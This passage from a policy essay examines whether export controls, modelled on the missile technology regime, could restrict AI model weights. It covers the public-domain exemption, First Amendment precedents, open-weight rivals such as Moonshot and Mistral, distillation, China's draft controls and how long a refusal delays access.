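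Existing export law offers an option between a letter to one company and a worldwide rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, to publish the technical features of the models that concern it. Every developer could then check its models against the same description. The Bureau would still have to decide which features make a model dangerous enough to control. The 2025 rule avoided that decision by counting operations, and the 2026 letter avoided it by naming two products.

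## Published weights and rival suppliers

A presumption of denial affects only companies that have to apply for a licence. A developer that publishes its weights usually doesn't need one, and a developer in another country follows its own government's export rules. Either can supply customers to whom American officials have refused to license sales.

### The public-domain exemption

The MTCR's Annex does not control software or technology "in the public domain", meaning that it has been made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright does not count as a restriction. American law has a similar exemption for published material. These exemptions exist because requiring a licence for a textbook that any foreigner can buy would protect nothing.

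The exemption makes little difference to Category I because nobody can publish a rocket stage, and someone who downloads a design for one still needs materials, a factory and several hundred experienced people. Published model weights, such as those Moonshot released for Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, are already the finished product.

Developers can attach conditions to the weights they publish. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. This requirement probably doesn't take the weights outside the exemption, because it concerns commercial hosting and people can still download and copy the weights.

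If American officials refused to let a company send its weights to a hospital in Brazil, the exemption would still let the company post them for the whole world, Brazil included. Closed developers have a strong reason not to, because they would be giving away their main product. But a company that makes its money elsewhere may be happy to publish. Alibaba, for instance, gives away its Qwen models to draw customers to its cloud service, according to Sharma.

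Without the exemption, Category I would rule out publication, because a published file has no particular buyer whose government could promise that nobody will copy it or pass it on. Publication is therefore either unrestricted or forbidden, depending on whether the rules include the exemption.

### Exempting publication or licensing it

The January 2025 rule exempted published weights, so it would have protected a given level of capability only until somebody published the weights of a model that had it.

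A government could instead require a licence to publish, as the Dutch government did in 2012. It made the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before he published research on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest and got the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement was valid.

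Officials would have a better argument for licensing the publication of weights than of virology papers, because a paper's reader still has to do the laboratory work. But the rule would bind only developers under their jurisdiction. An American licence requirement could stop Amazon from publishing a model, but not the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a "terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. For example, a developer could leave dangerous material out of a model's training data and test the model for dangerous abilities before release.

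In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate because a developer needs many of them to train the next model and they must physically cross a border.

Hosting companies are another possible point of control. Kimi K3 needs two of NVIDIA's B200 servers, so most businesses would rather pay a host than run it themselves. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favours working through the firms that provide access, although it says governments should drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

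Pressure on hosts would affect ordinary customers most, because a foreign intelligence agency has its own servers and a criminal group could rent some abroad under a false name. Sharma adds that an outright ban on downloading may not be lawful in the United States, and that every restriction Congress has enacted so far works through government purchasing.

### Whether weights are speech

The legal doubt comes from the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. In the 1990s they had to decide whether such rules could apply to encryption software, which the government then controlled as a munition.

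Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a cryptography book containing printed source code. The State Department said the book was in the public domain and needed no licence, but that a floppy disk with the same code did. In 1996 a federal judge upheld this distinction, reasoning that the government was regulating what the disk could do and not the ideas on it.

Other courts were more sympathetic. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California agreed that his source code was speech. It also found the licensing system unconstitutional, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to effective court review. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place.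 That April, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

These cases help developers of open models less than they appear to. Programmers read one another's source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can learn much from reading weights. Kimi K3's weights would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) relies on this difference and describes weights as primarily instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

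An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that a language model is a model of human expression and has a clear claim to be "pure speech" itself. The government would then have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, accepting that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional without treating all of them as suspect.

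Rozenshtein seems to have the stronger argument about the file itself, but no court has settled the question. A rule on publication is also much more open to a free-speech challenge than a rule on private transfers. A researcher who posts a model for others to study has a more plausible complaint than a company that wants to install its weights in a foreign data centre, because the company isn't trying to tell the public anything.

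Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. Bernstein's case suggests that these protections would be published criteria, a deadline for the decision and quick access to a judge. They would be worth having even if weights turn out not to be speech. The published parts of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic contained none of them.

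### Who could supply a comparable model

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three best overall. All three companies keep the weights of these models private. The best open-weight models come from China. Outside the United States and China, the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported.

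Amazon published an American alternative, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

| Companies | Country | Weights of their leading models | What an American presumption of denial would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | United States | Kept | Stop most exports |
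| Amazon | United States | Published (Ergo) | Nothing, unless it also covered publication |
| Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | China | Mostly published | Nothing directly |
| Mistral | France | Published (Large 4) | Nothing directly |

The number of suppliers matters less than how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were 4–7 months behind the best closed ones at computer attacks, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has "broadly held" since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

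Other measurements roughly agree. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index combining several tests to estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. An American government centre tested the same model and estimated a gap of about four months, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first customers in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August.

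The gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models varies widely by task, which a single number doesn't show. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July British and American officials tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the worst outcome for a victim, while the best closed models did so on about 20. It did better in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, reaching step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. These tests all involve hacking, so a government worried mainly about biological weapons can't assume that the gap there is the same.

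### How long a refusal would last

If the gap is 4–7 months, a foreign buyer who is refused a new model's weights can download a model with similar hacking ability about 4–7 months after the new model's release. The Biden administration gave companies four months to comply with its rule. If a government started writing rules only after it saw a dangerous model, a compliance period that long would use up most of the time before a similar model could be downloaded.

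Refusing to export missile technology delayed buyers far longer than withholding model weights does. India needed more than twenty years to replace the Russian engine technology it was refused, though export denial caused only some of that delay. Other countries still lacked the engine after India had it, but when Moonshot matches an American model and publishes the weights, every buyer who was refused the American model can get an equivalent the same day.

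How much this matters depends on why officials refused. If they want to keep a rival's army behind their own, they can refuse each new model, and the rival will stay several months behind for as long as the gap lasts. But if they want to keep a particular ability away from terrorists, refusing delays access only once, by those same several months, and the ability is permanently available after that.

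The length of the gap also depends on policy. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that three years of chip restrictions pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and may have helped them catch up. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits the chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead so far. Both could be true, since the controls may have made Chinese companies more efficient but still left them further behind than if they had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

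### Distillation

A rival can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The weaker model then learns to solve hard problems by imitating millions of worked solutions rather than by trial and error.

This can be very cheap. Suppose that a developer collects 10 million answers of about 3,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), and that the provider charges $10 per million tokens:

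10,000,000 × 3,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $10 = $300,000

If the developer spread the questions over 10,000 accounts and 100 days, each account would send ten a day, which would look like an ordinary customer's use. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, so the questions would be cheap by comparison even at a hundred times the price.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones, but distillation isn't illegal in itself. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

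The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second account seems more plausible, because distillation requires a capable model to start with, many chips and engineers who know what to ask, and answers alone don't reveal how to carry out a large training run efficiently. Distillation may still account for a month or two of the gap, but nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question.

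Distillation is an awkward problem for a rule modelled on Category I because it works through hosted access, the best substitute for handing over weights. A government could require providers to look for distillation and check who their heaviest users are. If it cut off foreigners completely, as the Commerce Department did in June, it would remove the substitute that makes refusing the weights tolerable.

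### China's own controls

The MTCR's members have not admitted China, but it has run a similar system of its own. It has promised to follow the MTCR's Guidelines, and in 2002 it adopted missile export regulations with a control list much like the MTCR's.

China is now writing rules for AI. In July 2026, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both open and closed models, though *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) cautions that any limits might apply only to future models, or never take effect.

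On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export control catalogue. The draft has two tiers, prohibited and restricted, a little like the MTCR. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. An industry researcher told the newspaper that "important" large models would be in the restricted tier. EconoTimes adds that the draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

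The draft does cover weights in some cases. If a Chinese company sent a model containing restricted technology abroad for a customer to run locally, that would count as an export, but use of the same model over a network would not. China's commerce ministry has made almost exactly the same distinction that the Biden administration made in 2025, between handing over the model and selling access to it.

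Like the Biden administration, the ministry left out technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It is less clear whether this exclusion covers a company's first release of a restricted model, since the model isn't public until then. AsiaOne mentions simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests some of those exports would still need a licence. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, when the rules were still a draft.

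China's motives only partly match those of the MTCR's founders. It wants to keep valuable technology at home, as much for commercial reasons as for security. But the ministry also cited systems that can write malicious software and attack critical infrastructure, and AsiaOne reports that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models had worried Beijing.

### Who would have to join

A no-undercut rule for the best closed models would need very few members, because every leading supplier is American. To cover models a few months behind, China would have to join. So would France, because of Mistral, and any other country that trained a comparable model.

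Consultation would also have to cover something the missile regime never needed to. Moonshot doesn't undercut an American refusal by selling to the refused hospital. It publishes a file for everyone, perhaps without knowing that anyone has refused anybody. A no-undercut rule for models would have to cover decisions to publish, and one company outside it could defeat the rest. Suppose that six developers could match a dangerous model within half a year and that each is 80% likely to hold back. The chance that all six do is only:

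0.8^6 ≈ 26%

North Korea did less damage by breaking the missile embargo than a supplier could do by publishing model weights, because North Korea had to build and ship every Scud it sold, and it wanted to be paid.

China would have little reason to join a rule that denied it American models while asking Chinese companies to stop publishing theirs. An agreement limited to demonstrated dangerous abilities might interest it more, because neither government wants a model that can shut down a power grid to be freely available. According to AsiaOne, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026. This falls far short of consulting each other about publication, but the MTCR also began as a few years of quiet talks.

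### How other countries reacted to the shutdown

The June 2026 order gave other countries a reason to look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released its open GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

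Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. Large models take a long time to train, so the shutdown can have affected little more than the timing and advertising of the releases. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, and low prices probably explain more of it than fear of the US government does. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than a bank or a ministry can.

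Some national plans also predate the shutdown. The European Union was already planning large AI computing centres in 2025. In November 2026 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, Xinhua reported. The order made such spending easier to defend, but did not start it.

Most countries could not become suppliers of frontier models even if they chose to. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind these models, and that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, keep open-weight models as a fallback and share the cost of computing with their neighbours.

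This makes AI different from drones. Turkey and South Korea took many years to build their own arms industries, but a country that cannot get American weights can download Chinese ones the same day. It then relies on an existing supplier instead of becoming a new one, much as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did when they bought Chinese armed drones. Singapore's national model and the Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen.

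Sharma warns that these countries may be exchanging one dependence for another. They can keep a model they have downloaded, but they will want the next version, and Beijing may stop its companies from publishing it. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" service that would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, but retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Switching is still fairly easy, and several Southeast Asian projects mix American and Chinese models so that neither supplier can coerce them.

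### What a few months are worth

Even a short delay is somewhat useful if people act on it. AISI says the gap gives advance notice of when an ability will become available without a closed developer's safeguards. If a closed model can find a new kind of flaw in June, and an open one can do so in November, defenders have five months to find and repair those flaws first.

What they gain depends on how quickly they work. If software owners repair 30% of the remaining flaws each month, 17% are left after five months:

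0.7^5 ≈ 17%

If they repair only 5% a month, 77% remain and the delay has achieved little. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that models already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. They also note that the attacks seen so far mostly used familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched systems, which organisations could have fixed years ago.

But defenders need the model during those months. While the June order was in force, it wasted this advantage because security teams lost the models too. Refusing to export weights while keeping hosted access open would work better. A hospital in São Paulo could then use a model to check its systems without having a copy of the weights.

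For biological weapons, a few months would help less on their own, because developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes longer. But if a government learned in June that a closed model could get beginners past the hardest laboratory steps, it could press DNA suppliers to improve their screening before an open model had the same ability. It could also give the test results to Moonshot and the Chinese government and ask them not to publish a model with that ability.
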